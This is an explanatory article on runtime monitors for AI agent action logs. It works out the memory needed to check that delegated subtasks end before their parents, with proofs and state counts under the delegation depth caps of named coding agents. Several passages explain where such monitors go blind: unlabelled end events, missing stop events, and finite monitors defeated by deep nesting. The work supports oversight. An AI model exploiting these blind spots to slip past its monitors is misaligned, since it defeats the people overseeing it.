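# How much memory a runtime monitor needs to check nested and matched properties in AI agent action logs

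## What does it mean to monitor an agent's action log?

Runtime verification means checking a program while it runs. A second program, the monitor, reads a record of the first program's actions and raises an alarm when the record breaks a stated rule. The monitor needs no model of the program it watches, which makes it attractive for AI agents, in which a language model decides step by step which tools to use and which tasks to delegate. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues that the opaque reasoning of language models makes formal verification before deployment impractical, but that a monitor can still check their observable behaviour against safety constraints.

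To check a log against a rule, the monitor has to store some information about the events it has already read. For a rule such as "delete no files once the review has started", it only needs to store whether the review has started. Rules about delegation can require more, because a delegated task may delegate in turn, and the monitor must keep track of which tasks are still running and who started them. The memory needed depends on the rule, on how deep the delegation goes and, less obviously, on what the agent's log contains.

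### What an agent records

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code pass parts of a job to subagents, which are separate instances of the agent with their own instructions and tools. Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example of a subagent that runs tests and analyses the failures. Some systems also let subagents start other subagents. OpenClaw, another agent system, gives the tools for this only to agents whose depth is below a set limit. Claude Code allowed up to five levels when it introduced nested delegation in June 2026, according to the third-party site claudefa.st.

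Claude Code exposes these steps through hooks, which are commands that run at fixed points in a session. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists an event that fires before each tool call and others that fire when the call succeeds or fails. `SubagentStart` fires when a subagent starts and `SubagentStop` when it finishes. Both carry an `agent_type`, which names the type of agent, and an `agent_id`, which identifies the individual subagent. A script that writes the events to a file in the order they arrive produces an action log.

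A more general format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which still have "Development" status, define spans for operations such as invoking an agent.

For example, a coding agent working on a single change might start a planning task P, which delegates writing tests to task T, which in turn delegates a test run to task R. The event +T means that T has started, and -T means that it has finished. A task is open between its start and finish events. Tool calls would appear between these events, but they don't matter here. The table shows a correct log beside a faulty one.

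| Event | Correct log | Open afterwards | Faulty log | Open afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +P | P | +P | P |
| 2 | +T | P, T | +T | P, T |
| 3 | +R | P, T, R | +R | P, T, R |
| 4 | -R | P, T | -T | P, R |
| 5 | -T | P | -R | P |
| 6 | -P | none | -P | none |

Both logs contain the same six events and differ only in the order of events 4 and 5. Both reach a nesting depth of three, which is the number of tasks open inside one another after event 3. In the faulty log, T finishes at event 4 while the test run it requested is still going, so whatever T returned to P cannot have taken the final test result into account.

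### Logs, properties and verdicts

Formal language theory provides the terms for stating rules about such sequences. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) models a log as a word, meaning a sequence of letters from a finite alphabet. The alphabet in the example has six letters, a start and an end for each of the three kinds of task. It is finite only because the letters record whether a task is a P, T or R, and many tasks can share a kind. If the letters also recorded a unique identifier for each task, every new task would need new letters.

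A property is the set of logs that a rule allows. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) uses this definition. It makes the difficulty of checking a rule a question about a set of words, and formal language theory has results on such questions.

A monitor reads the log once, event by event, and gives one of three verdicts after each event. The verdict is *violated* if no continuation of the log so far belongs to the set, *satisfied* if every continuation does, and *undecided* otherwise. The log so far counts as one of its own continuations. In the classical setting that Bollig describes, the monitor receives every event and has no information about the system, so it must allow for every possible continuation.

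A verdict other than *undecided* is therefore final. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) makes this a condition for being a monitor. An ordinary finite automaton does not meet this condition, because its yes or no applies only to the word read so far, and the next letter can reverse it. For example, after +P +T +R nothing has gone wrong, so the log is inside the allowed set, but the verdict is *undecided* because event 4 could still violate the property.

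Aceto and colleagues prove that, if finite logs count as well as infinite ones, a monitor can catch every violation and every satisfaction without error only for trivial properties, those that allow every log or none. The empty log either satisfies or violates the property, so such a monitor must give its verdict before the first event. That verdict is final, so it applies to every log that could follow. Useful monitors are therefore one-sided or incomplete, and for many rules of conduct, detecting violations matters more than detecting satisfactions.

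Safety properties are those for which a monitor can detect every violation. Bollig defines them for infinite words. Adapted to finite logs, the definition is that a property is a safety property if every forbidden log has a beginning that no continuation can make allowed. Any continuation of a forbidden log also continues that beginning, so it is forbidden too. A property is therefore a safety property exactly when every beginning of an allowed log is also allowed.

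### The parent-child property

The faulty log breaks the rule that *no task ends while a task it delegated is open*. More precisely, if event *i* ends task *x*, then every task that *x* delegated before event *i* has ended before event *i*. In a sequential log, where only the innermost task is active, the parent of a new task is the most recently started task that is still open.

The rule is worded only for direct children, but it also covers grandchildren. Suppose that *x* ends while its grandchild *z* is open, and let *y* be the task between them. If *y* is also open, *x* has broken the rule. If *y* has already ended, *y* has broken the rule, because it could delegate *z* only while running, and *z* is still open. The same argument works at any depth.

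This is a safety property, since no later event can undo a premature end. On the faulty log, a monitor with enough memory outputs *undecided* for the first three events and *violated* from event 4 on, even though no task is open after event 6. On the correct log, it outputs *undecided* after every event, including the last, because the agent might start another plan and make the mistake there.

Neither the parent-child property nor the rule "every started task eventually ends" implies the other. The faulty log violates the parent-child property but satisfies the second rule, since P, T and R all end. A log that stops after +P +T +R satisfies the parent-child property but leaves three tasks open. A finite log can show that the parent-child property was violated, but it can't refute the second rule, because an open task could still end later. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022)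 notes that a monitor can only ever answer "unknown" for the unbounded rule "every *a* is eventually followed by *b*".

The parent-child property does not hold in every sensible system. OpenTracing, an older tracing standard, allows parents that do not depend on their children's results, and its diagrams of valid timings include a child that starts after its parent has ended. Claude Code permits something similar at the top level. When the main agent finishes responding, its `Stop` event lists background tasks that are still running, which Anthropic says lets a hook distinguish a finished session from one that is waiting for background work. The property makes sense when the parent needs the child's result, or when someone has to be responsible for the child while it runs. Whoever writes the monitor has to decide which delegations meet either condition.

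### What the end events must name

Whether the property says anything at all depends on the log format. Take the labels off the end events, so that each one records only that some task has finished. Both example logs then turn into the same sequence:

+P +T +R - - -

No monitor can give different verdicts on identical input, however much memory it has. When end events have no task label, the natural convention is that each one closes the newest open task. An open child is always newer than its parent, so under this convention it closes first and can never appear to outlive its parent. The monitor can then detect only one fault, an end event that arrives when no task is open.

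So the property is meaningful only if each end event is labelled with the kind or identity of the task it ends. The kind is enough to detect the error in the faulty log, where -T arrives while the newest open task is an R. But if one test-writing task delegates to another, the log +T +T -T does not show which has finished, and a monitor that assumes it was the inner one will miss an outer task that ended early. When there is only one kind of task, labelling end events by kind adds no information. Identifiers remove the ambiguity but require an unbounded set of labels, and they become hard to do without once subtasks run in parallel.

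Existing log formats identify tasks. Claude Code's subagent events include a kind and an identifier, and OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API* gives each span its own identifier and the identifier of the trace that contains it. A task's parent can be harder to recover. Anthropic lists no parent field for `SubagentStart`, so a monitor that relies only on these events has to infer the parent from their order.

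Start and end events also do not always mark the start and end of a task, as +T and -T do. `SubagentStart` fires again when Claude resumes a subagent, so a second start does not always mean a second task. A hook can respond to `SubagentStop` by keeping the subagent running, in which case the event marked only an attempt to finish. `SubagentStop` also fires for internal agents that Claude Code runs for its own features, such as prompt suggestions, and its type field may then be empty. A monitor that treats every `SubagentStop` as -T will therefore close tasks that were never delegated.

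A monitor can also give wrong results when events are missing from the log. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, filed a bug report titled *subagentStop never fires for background subagents*. The user reported that background subagents produced a start event and nothing after it. On such a log, a monitor for the parent-child property raises an alarm as soon as the parent ends, even if the child has already finished. This is one user's account of one product, but the theory assumes a complete log, so anyone deploying a monitor has to check that the log is complete.

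### Three kinds of memory

From here on, we assume that the log is complete, that tasks run one at a time, and that every end event names the kind of an open task. Under these assumptions, three models describe most of what a monitor has to keep in memory.

A finite-state monitor has a fixed number of possible memory contents, called states, however long the log grows. Bollig formally defines it as a Moore machine, which has a finite set of states, a starting state, a table that gives the next state for each pair of state and event, and an output for each state. A property is *regular* if the output of some such machine distinguishes exactly the logs that satisfy the property from those that don't.

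A monitor with a counter also stores a whole number that it can raise by one, lower by one and compare with zero. If it counts open tasks, the number is three after event 3 of the example and two after event 4, in both the correct log and the faulty one.

A stack instead holds a list, and the monitor can add or remove entries only at the newest end. After event 3, the list is P, T, R. If the next event is -R, it matches R, the newest entry, and the monitor removes R. If the next event is -T, it does not match R, and the monitor reports a violation.

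The class of properties that goes with the stack is called *context-free*, after the grammars that describe it. One such grammar has a single symbol S and these rules:

S → (nothing)
S → +P S -P S
S → +T S -T S
S → +R S -R S

A derivation starts from S and replaces each S with the right-hand side of some rule until no S is left. The logs produced this way are the well-nested ones, in which every end event closes the newest open task and no task stays open. The correct log comes from the P rule, with the T rule applied inside it and the R rule inside that. The faulty log has no derivation because the events between +T and its -T must themselves be well-nested, and a lone +R is not. The parent-child property allows the well-nested logs and all their beginnings, a larger set that is also context-free. In general, a property is context-free if a grammar of this form generates exactly the logs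 it allows or, equivalently, if a finite-state machine with one stack can recognise them. The textbook definition lets the machine have several possible moves at a step, but no choice is needed here because each event determines what happens to the stack. Every regular property is context-free, but some context-free properties are not regular.

Whether a property is a safety property is independent of how much memory a monitor needs to check it. The definition of safety concerns when a violation becomes visible, while the memory models concern how much of the past a monitor must keep to detect it. "No test run starts before some test-writing task has started" is a safety property that a monitor can check with three states. "The log contains at least one test run" takes just as little memory to check, but it is not a safety property, since a log without a test run may still get one later.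 Bollig classifies eight short formulas of temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. Automata with finitely many states can express all eight, but only two are safety properties.

A monitor can detect a violation of the parent-child property at the event that causes it, but if nesting can be arbitrarily deep, no fixed number of states is enough to catch every violation.

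## Which properties can a monitor with finitely many states check?

When a rule is simple, the whole table of a finite-state monitor fits on a few lines. For example, three states are enough to check the rule "no deletion without an earlier approval", where one approval covers every later deletion.

| State | approve | delete | any other event | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| waiting | approved | failed | waiting | undecided |
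| approved | approved | approved | approved | satisfied |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | violated |

The monitor starts in *waiting*. On the log "edit, approve, delete", it moves to *approved* at the second event and outputs *satisfied* from then on, because no later event can break the rule. On "edit, delete, approve", it moves to *failed* at the second event, and the later approval doesn't change that. Between events, the monitor stores only which of the three states it is in.

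In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart build the same machine for a known hazard in C++ programs, that of a thread starting before initialisation has finished. Their rule is slightly stricter than the one about deletions, since it also requires initialisation to happen at some point. The monitors are still the same because, as long as neither event has occurred, both rules can still be either satisfied or broken.

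### Retries and locks

A monitor for "at most three retries in a row" only has to count to three. States 0 to 3 record how many retries have occurred since the last event of any other type. Any other event resets the count to 0, and a retry raises it by one, except in state 3, where a retry leads to a permanent *violated* state. The monitor therefore has five states, or *k* + 2 for a limit of *k* retries. No state has the verdict *satisfied*, because four retries in a row could always follow.

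Suppose that an agent takes a named lock before it changes a shared file, and that it must release each of the *m* locks before taking it again. A monitor with finitely many states can check this rule, even though it has to match releases with takes, much as end events are matched with start events in a delegation log. The state is the set of locks that the agent holds. Taking a lock adds it to the set, releasing a lock removes it, and taking a lock that is already in the set is a violation. Releasing a lock that the agent doesn't hold doesn't break this rule and leaves the set unchanged. For two locks A and B, the possible sets are {}, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. For *m* locks there are 2^*m* possible sets, so the monitor has 2^*m* + 1 states, including one for *violated*.

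The number of states grows fast as locks are added, but the memory in bits is only the logarithm of the number of states. Twenty locks give 1,048,577 states, which fit into 21 bits, one for each lock and one for the violation. A programmer would run one small monitor per lock, with the states *free*, *held* and *violated*, rather than write out the full table. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, describe tools that work this way for any rule with parameters and keep one monitor object for every combination of parameter values. The total memory is fixed only if the set of names is fixed.

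A monitor with finite memory can check even some nesting requirements. If the agent must also release its locks in the reverse of the order in which it took them, the monitor stores an ordered list of held locks instead of a set. No lock can appear twice on the list, so the number of possible lists is finite. Three locks give 16 lists, and ten locks give 9,864,101, compared with 1,024 sets for ten locks. Delegated tasks differ from locks because a planning task can delegate another planning task. Many tasks of the same kind can therefore be open at once, and the parent-child property doesn't limit how many.

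### When two logs can share a state

To prove that checking a property requires at least a given number of states, or infinitely many, we need a way to reason about all possible monitors at once. The mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode provided one in 1957.

A continuation *w* separates two beginnings of logs, *u* and *v*, if the rule allows one of the logs *uw* and *vw* and forbids the other. The continuation may be empty. A monitor's next state depends only on its current state and the next event, so if it is in the same state after *u* and after *v*, it will also be in the same state after *uw* and after *vw*, whatever *w* is. It then gives the same output on both logs, and if *w* separates *u* from *v*, that output is wrong for one of them. A correct monitor can therefore be in the same state after two beginnings only if no continuation separates them.

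Two beginnings are in the same class when no continuation separates them. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a property is regular exactly when it has finitely many classes, and the smallest monitor for it has one state per class. The argument above proves one direction, since different classes need different states. For the other direction, we use the classes as states, and event *e* leads from the class of *u* to the class of *ue*. The choice of *u* within its class doesn't matter. If *v* is in the same class, no continuation *w* can separate *ue* from *ve*, because *e* followed by *w* would then separate *u* from *v*.

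The theorem shows that the obvious monitor for the locks is the smallest possible. If the agent holds lock A after one beginning but not after another, taking A next is a violation only after the first, so beginnings that leave different sets of locks held belong to different classes. The retry rule also needs all five of its states. For example, one more retry is a violation after three retries but not after two, so those two beginnings belong to different classes.

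The theorem is about which logs a rule allows, whereas a monitor gives one of three verdicts. This difference doesn't matter for safety properties, because the verdict is *violated* on exactly the forbidden logs, but it can matter a lot for other properties. For example, "the log contains as many approvals as deletions" has infinitely many classes, one for each possible difference between the two counts. But later events can always restore or upset the balance, so the correct verdict is *undecided* after every event. A monitor with a single state can output that verdict every time, which is correct but useless. Aceto and colleagues point out that every property has a monitor that never contradicts it, if the monitor is allowed to remain undecided forever.

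### Why unlimited nesting is out of reach

The usual textbook argument needs only one kind of task, T. After *i* start events, *i* end events complete a well-nested log. After a larger number *j* of start events, the same *i* end events leave *j* − *i* tasks open, so the log is not well-nested. The two beginnings therefore belong to different classes. This holds for every pair of different numbers, so there are infinitely many classes, and no finite-state monitor can recognise the well-nested logs.

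This argument applies to a complete log, but a running monitor sees only the log so far. The open tasks might still finish, so after *j* starts and *i* ends the correct verdict is *undecided*. A running monitor has to recognise the set of well-nested logs together with all their beginnings, which is a safety property.

The same proof works for this set if the continuation has one more end event. After *i* starts, a run of *i* + 1 ends is a violation, because the last end arrives when no task is open. After *j* starts, the same run is allowed, because at least *i* + 1 tasks were open. The monitor can detect the violation at the event that causes it, whether or not the log is finished. The continuation again separates every pair of beginnings, so there are infinitely many classes.

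One might object that an end event with no open task is a fault in the logging and not in the agent's behaviour. The proof doesn't depend on such events. Start a planning task P, let *i* or *j* tasks of kind T follow, each delegated by the one before, and continue both logs with *i* ends of T and then the end of P. If there were *i* tasks, all of them have finished when P ends. If there were *j*, then P ends while *j* − *i* of them are still open, which violates the parent-child property. For *i* = 1 and *j* = 2 the two logs are:

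+P +T -T -P
+P +T +T -T -P

Every end event here names the kind of an open task, and only the second log contains a violation.

The same reasoning shows how short a log can make a given monitor fail. A monitor with *n* states must reach the same state after two of the *n* + 1 beginnings in which P is followed by between 0 and *n* starts of T. It therefore gives the same verdict on two logs, only one of which contains a violation, so it either misses the violation or raises a false alarm. A monitor with 1,000 states makes one of these mistakes on some log with at most 2,001 events and a nesting depth of at most 1,001. The argument does not apply if the system caps delegation below that depth.

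### What temporal logic can express

People rarely write monitors as tables. They write a formula, and a program translates it. Among the notations for this, Bauer and colleagues single out variants of linear temporal logic (LTL) as especially popular in runtime verification. Pnueli introduced LTL into computer science in 1977. It adds operators about time to the usual *and*, *or* and *not*. "Next *a*" holds if there is a next event and *a* holds there. "*a* until *b*" holds if *b* holds now or at some later event and *a* holds at every event before that. "Always" and "eventually" refer to the present and all later events, and "once" to the present and all earlier ones. The three rules above become:

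- always (delete → once approve)
- always not (retry and next (retry and next (retry and next retry)))
- always (take A → not next ((not release A) until take A))

The last formula covers only lock A. Covering *m* locks requires joining *m* such formulas with *and*. The combined formula's length is proportional to *m*, but its smallest monitor has 2^*m* + 1 states, so the monitor's table can be large even when the formula is short.

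Pnueli's logic was designed for infinite sequences, and some formulas change their meaning on finite logs. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, gives the example of "always eventually *a*". On an infinite sequence, this formula means that *a* holds infinitely often. On a finite log, both it and "eventually always *a*" mean only that *a* holds at the last event. Anyone who copies such a formula from a specification for a system that never stops will end up checking a different property.

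On finite logs, LTL can express exactly the star-free properties, an equivalence that *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) credits to Kamp (1968) and to McNaughton and Papert (1971). An ordinary regular expression describes sequences using choice, concatenation and the star, which stands for any number of repetitions. A star-free expression has no star but may use "everything except". Every star-free property is regular, so every LTL formula on finite logs has a finite-state monitor, a fact that *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) treats as well known. No LTL formula can state the parent-child property for unlimited nesting, because that property has infinitely many classes and a regular property has only finitely many.

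LTL also can't express some properties that need very little memory. Suppose an agent has to write a checkpoint at every second event and may write additional checkpoints in between. Three states are enough to check this, two to track whether the next event is odd or even and one for *violated*. On a run of checkpoints, this monitor alternates between *odd* and *even* forever. The smallest monitor for a star-free property never alternates like this. If the same sequence of events keeps repeating, it eventually ends each repetition in the same state. Theorists call such monitors "counter-free", which is a little misleading because the retry monitor is counter-free and counts to three. LTL can't express properties that require counting in a cycle.

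De Giacomo and Vardi therefore propose linear dynamic logic on finite traces, in which a formula can contain a regular expression that selects positions in the log. The checkpoint rule becomes

[(true; true)*; true] checkpoint

Each "true" moves one event forward from the start of the log, so the expression in square brackets selects every position an odd number of steps after the first event. The formula requires a checkpoint at each of them. The logic can express all regular properties, and testing whether a formula can be satisfied is in PSPACE, the same complexity class as for LTL. Plain regular expressions are another option, but *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) considers them too low-level for specifications because they have no direct way to express *not* or *and*. Smith and Vardi (2025), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, put finite automata into the formulas and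 reached the same expressive power. None of these logics can express unlimited nesting, because they express only regular properties.

### From a formula to a monitor

Formulas that refer only to the past are the easiest to translate into monitors. "*a* since *b*" means that *b* held at some event up to now and *a* has held at every event after it. It is true now if *b* holds now, or if *a* holds now and "*a* since *b*" was true one event earlier. So a monitor can update the answer by storing one bit, the previous answer. "Once approve" means "true since approve", and a monitor for the deletion rule stores only its bit and a record of whether a violation has occurred. A monitor for a formula with *n* past operators needs about *n* bits, so it has at most about 2^*n* states.

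Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022), in *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages*, recall that formulas about the past and formulas about the future can express the same properties of finite logs. Every LTL safety property can therefore take the form "always *a*", where *a* refers only to the past. For *a*, one can use a past formula that is true at the last event of a log exactly when that log is allowed. In a safety property, every beginning of an allowed log is also allowed, so *a* is also true at every earlier event. However, De Giacomo and colleagues (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, report that past formulas give an exponential improvement when one builds the automaton, but that converting between the two forms takes a lot of computation, so only people who write their rule about the past to begin with benefit.

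Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart give a general construction for formulas about the future. Their verdicts correspond to *violated*, *satisfied* and *undecided*, but are based on infinite continuations of the log. They build two automata from a formula, one that accepts the infinite logs satisfying it and one that accepts those violating it. Both are Büchi automata, which accept an infinite log if some run on it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. A Büchi automaton may have several possible next states for the same event, so after a finite log it could be in any of a set of states.

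Next comes a check on each state of both automata, to find out whether the automaton could still accept some infinite log from there. States that fail the check are dead ends. The verdict can then be read off the two sets of possible states:

- If the automaton for the formula has only dead ends left, no continuation can satisfy the formula, and the verdict is *violated*.
- If the automaton for its negation has only dead ends left, every continuation satisfies the formula, and the verdict is *satisfied*.
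- If both automata have a live state left, the verdict is *undecided*.

Finally, each pair of sets becomes one state of an ordinary table, and a standard algorithm merges states that give the same verdicts however the log continues. For the C++ rule, the two automata have two states each and the combined table has four. Merging leaves three, the same three as in the table for deletions. For finite logs, the construction uses ordinary finite automata instead of Büchi automata, and a dead end is a state with no path to an accepting state.

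Turning a formula into an automaton can increase its size exponentially, and turning sets of states into single states can do so again, so in the worst case the table's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues cite a proof that for some formulas every monitor in table form is this large. Their implementation skips the second step and updates the two sets of states as it reads the log, which takes one bit of memory for each automaton state.

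Typical formulas need far fewer states than the worst case. Bauer and colleagues tested their construction on 97 LTL formulas from specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues gathered from real projects. For 54 of them, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula, and the monitor was always smaller than the two automata it came from. Bauer and colleagues caution that the small sizes are due to these particular formulas and not to their method. The lock rule supports this caution because it is an ordinary rule with an exponentially large table, although it splits easily into one small monitor per lock.

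The other 43 formulas produced a monitor with a single state, which always outputs *undecided*. No finite log can settle those rules, so more memory would not help. Monic, a tool built by Chen and colleagues, can help find such rules before deployment by reporting which verdicts a monitor can still reach. It can also reveal mistakes in a formula. Chen and colleagues compare a rule that must hold for every registration of a component with the same rule without its initial "always", which concerns only the first event. The shorter formula can be satisfied or violated, but the longer one can only be violated. A developer who expected both verdicts and sees only one has probably written the wrong formula.

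### Testing a new rule

The Myhill–Nerode theorem also gives a way to test a new rule by hand, before anyone chooses a logic or a tool.

1. List the events that the rule mentions and treat all others as one event, "other". If the rule depends on identifiers that are new for every task, there is no finite list, and the method doesn't apply.
2. Start with the empty log as the representative of the first class. Extend it by each event in turn.
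3. Compare each extended log with the representatives found so far. If there is one that no continuation separates from it, the event leads to that class. Otherwise the extended log represents a new class, and has to be extended in the same way.
4. If no new classes turn up, the result is the transition table of the smallest monitor. If they keep turning up, look for an infinite series of beginnings in which some continuation separates any two. Finding one proves that no finite-state monitor exists.

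Steps 3 and 4 take some ingenuity, and a series of new classes that seems endless might still stop. For certain rules, such as those given as a stack machine with only one possible move at each step, an algorithm can decide whether finitely many states are enough.

The rule "no commit unless the tests have passed since the last edit", with the events *edit*, *pass*, *fail* and *commit*, sorts logs into three classes. A commit is allowed after the empty log, because there is no edit to test. A commit after an edit is a violation, so the log "edit" represents a new class, *untested*. From the empty log, the other three events lead to no new class. From *untested*, a pass leads back to the class of the empty log, another edit or a failure changes nothing, and a commit leads to the third class, *violated*. No later event can undo a violation, so the search ends there.

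Whoever fills in the table has to decide what happens after "edit, pass, fail". As worded, the rule still allows a commit, because the tests did pass after the edit. If the author meant that the most recent test run must have passed, the failure has to lead back to *untested*. Both monitors have three states, but they will give different verdicts on real logs.

If the deletion rule is changed so that each deletion uses up one approval, no finite-state monitor can check it. Under this rule, *i* approvals allow at most *i* deletions. For any *j* larger than *i*, a run of *i* + 1 deletions is a violation after *i* approvals but allowed after *j*. Every number of approvals therefore has its own class, so there are infinitely many classes. This is the same proof as for nested tasks, with approvals in place of starts and deletions in place of ends.

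The result depends on letting unused approvals accumulate without limit. If a new approval replaces an unused one, the monitor only has to track whether an approval is available, and three states are enough. If the system issues no new approval while five are unused, seven states are enough.

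## What changes when delegation depth is capped?

Capping the nesting depth lets a monitor check delegated tasks with finitely many states, just as capping unused approvals does for the stricter deletion rule. If at most *D* tasks can be open inside one another, the list of open tasks has at most *D* entries. With *k* kinds of task, there are finitely many such lists, so the monitor can use one state for each.

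In this section, every end event must name the kind of the newest open task, and no start event may raise the nesting depth above *D*. An end event that matches no open task is therefore also a violation. So far we have assumed that no such event occurs.

### Counting the states

There is one list with no entries, *k* lists with one entry, *k*² with two, and so on up to *k*^*D* with *D* entries. For two or more kinds, the total is

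1 + k + k² + … + k^D = (k^(D+1) − 1) / (k − 1)

and the monitor has one more state, *violated*. (With a single kind the sum is just *D* + 1.) A start event adds its kind to the end of the list, or leads to *violated* if the list already has *D* entries. An end event removes the last entry if the kinds match and leads to *violated* if they don't.

For the three kinds P, T and R and a depth of three, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 lists, so the monitor has 41 states. On the faulty log it goes through these:

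| Event | State afterwards | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | empty list | undecided |
| +P | P | undecided |
| +T | P, T | undecided |
| +R | P, T, R | undecided |
| -T | violated | violated |
| -R | violated | violated |
| -P | violated | violated |

In the state "P, T, R", five of the six possible events lead to *violated*, because any of the three starts would exceed the cap, and -P and -T don't match the newest entry. The sixth event, -R, leads back to "P, T". A developer who wants separate alarms for excessive depth and for a premature end needs a second final state, for a total of 42 states.

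### Why no two states can merge

Let *u* and *v* be two different lists of open tasks, with *u* at least as long as *v*. If both logs continue by ending the tasks of *u*, newest first, the continuation is allowed after *u* but not after *v*. After *v*, either some end event names a different kind from the newest task still open, or an end event arrives when no task is open. If neither happened, the two lists would be identical.

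For example, the continuation -R -T -P is allowed after "P, T, R". After "P, R", -R is allowed but -T is a violation, because the newest open task is then P.

So for any two different lists, some continuation of the log leads to different verdicts. A log of only start events can produce any list, and no list can share a state with *violated*, because the verdicts differ. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, no correct monitor has fewer than 41 states. The continuations used in the proof contain only end events, so they never take a log above the cap. The count is therefore the same whether the monitor reports excessive starts or the agent system prevents them.

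The proof uses end events that match no open task. If the log format guarantees that these never occur, the monitor doesn't need to store the kind of the oldest open task, because when only one task is open, any end event must belong to that task. In the example, 15 states are then enough.

The formula also assumes that any kind of task can delegate to any other. In Claude Code, a user can prevent one type of subagent from delegating by removing `Agent` from its list of tools. Suppose there are ten kinds of task and a depth limit of five, but only two kinds may delegate. Every entry except the last must then be one of those two, so the number of states falls from 111,112 to 312.

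### A large table, a short list

With ten kinds and a depth limit of one, the monitor has 12 states. With a limit of five, it has 111,112 states and needs 17 bits to store the current one.

The transition table is much larger than the memory for the current state, because it has one entry for each pair of state and event. With ten kinds and five levels, it has 20 × 111,112 = 2,222,240 entries, which take up about 4.7 megabytes at 17 bits each. Each further level makes the table about ten times larger, and at a depth of ten the monitor has more than 11 billion states.

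The same monitor can work without this table by storing the list of open tasks in an array with *D* slots and computing the next state by adding or removing a label. With ten kinds, a slot has eleven possible contents (ten labels or nothing), which fit into four bits. Five levels take 20 bits, three more than the minimum of 17, and ten levels take 40. One of the unused bit patterns can stand for *violated*. The array grows linearly with the depth limit, while the table grows exponentially.

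### The limits in use

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a depth setting called `agents.max_depth`. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, as of June 2026, the default is 1 and the main session counts as 0, so the main agent can start subagents but they can't start their own. Users can raise the value, but OpenAI advises against this unless they need recursive delegation, because with a higher limit, broad instructions can lead to repeated rounds of new agents and higher costs.

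OpenClaw caps delegation at five levels by default. Its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, in an October 2026 copy, gives the permitted range as 1 to 5, so users can lower the limit but not raise it.

Claude Code's default cap on delegation depth started at five levels in June (Anthropic, 2026). According to the changelog, nesting was off by default from 21 July, and the default became three levels on 24 July (Anthropic, 2026). With ten kinds of task, the smallest monitor would have gone from 111,112 states to 12 and then to 1,112 in about six weeks.

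In November 2026, Claude Code's default limit on subagent depth was still three levels below the main conversation. Anthropic explains that a subagent at the limit doesn't get the `Agent` tool, so it has to do the work itself. A fork, which is a subagent that inherits the whole conversation, still has the tool in its list, but using it at the limit returns an error. Users can change the limit with the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH`.

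| System | Documentation as of | Default depth | What users can change | States for ten kinds at the default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | June 2026 | 1 | can raise it | 12 |
| Claude Code | November 2026 | 3 | can raise or lower it | 1,112 |
| OpenClaw | October 2026 | 5 | can only lower it | 111,112 |

These depths don't include the main session. If the log also records the main session as a task, the monitor needs just one more state, because that task is always the oldest entry.

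According to the documentation, the runtime enforces the limit in all three systems. Outsiders can't easily confirm this for Claude Code, because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program without a public source repository. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the source code of 13 coding agents but excluded Claude Code for this reason.

Some systems set no fixed limit on depth. OpenAI's programming interface for multi-agent runs, for example, limits how many subagents are active at once but not how deep the tree can grow. Without a fixed limit, there is no *D* from which to build a finite-state monitor.

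### What an agent can produce and what a monitor must store

It is tempting to infer the monitor's memory from the agent's. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, sort agents by memory into classes that resemble those for monitors. Their model separates the controller, which is the program that runs the agent, from the policy, usually a language model, which chooses among the actions that the controller permits. A trace is a sequence of pairs, each consisting of an input, such as a tool's output, and the action that the agent took in response. The version of January 2026 contains three theorems about the set of traces that have a nonzero probability:

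- If everything that can influence later decisions fits into a fixed number of control states, the set is regular.
- If the controller also has a stack, but no other memory that can grow, the set is context-free. This includes strict call-return controllers, where each call adds an entry and each return removes one.
- If the controller can read and write an unbounded store in any order, the set is recursively enumerable. This means that a program can list all its members, so it will eventually confirm any possible trace but may search forever for an impossible one.

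The proof of the first theorem builds an automaton with a state for each control state and a transition for each permitted step. Every state is accepting because a run can stop anywhere. The second proof adds the stack to this construction.

For the third class, Koohestani and colleagues also claim the converse, that every recursively enumerable set of traces is the trace set of some controller. This can be true only if unfinished runs don't count. Otherwise, a controller's trace set must contain every prefix of each of its traces, and many recursively enumerable sets don't.

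Three versions of a flight-booking agent, all using the same tools, illustrate the three classes. The simplest has a fixed set of fields to fill in, such as destination, date and budget. The second puts "check the calendar" on a stack of tasks and returns to planning the trip after checking it. The third takes notes in files and can reread them at any time.

The theorems describe which logs an agent can produce, not how much memory a monitor needs to check them. An agent with very little memory can still be hard to monitor. For example, a controller with a single state can permit every start and end event at any time. Its set of logs is regular because it contains every possible sequence of these events. But that set includes all the logs used in the proof that no finite-state monitor can check unlimited nesting, so the proof applies to this controller too.

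An agent with a lot of memory can still be easy to monitor. Claude Code's subagents can keep notes in files across sessions if the user turns this on. If nothing limits the size of those files, the agent belongs to the third class. But if delegation is capped at three levels and there are ten kinds of task, a monitor for the nesting rule needs only 1,112 states. The number of states depends on the depth limit, not on what the agent has stored in its files.

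If the runtime makes every task wait for its subtasks, every log satisfies the rule, and a monitor that always answers *undecided* is never wrong. Claude Code comes close to this in interactive terminal sessions, where by default a subagent doesn't finish until it has the results of any background subagents it started. In non-interactive use, it stops waiting if the user turns off a setting called fork mode. A nested subagent can then outlast the one that started it, so the monitor may have something to catch.

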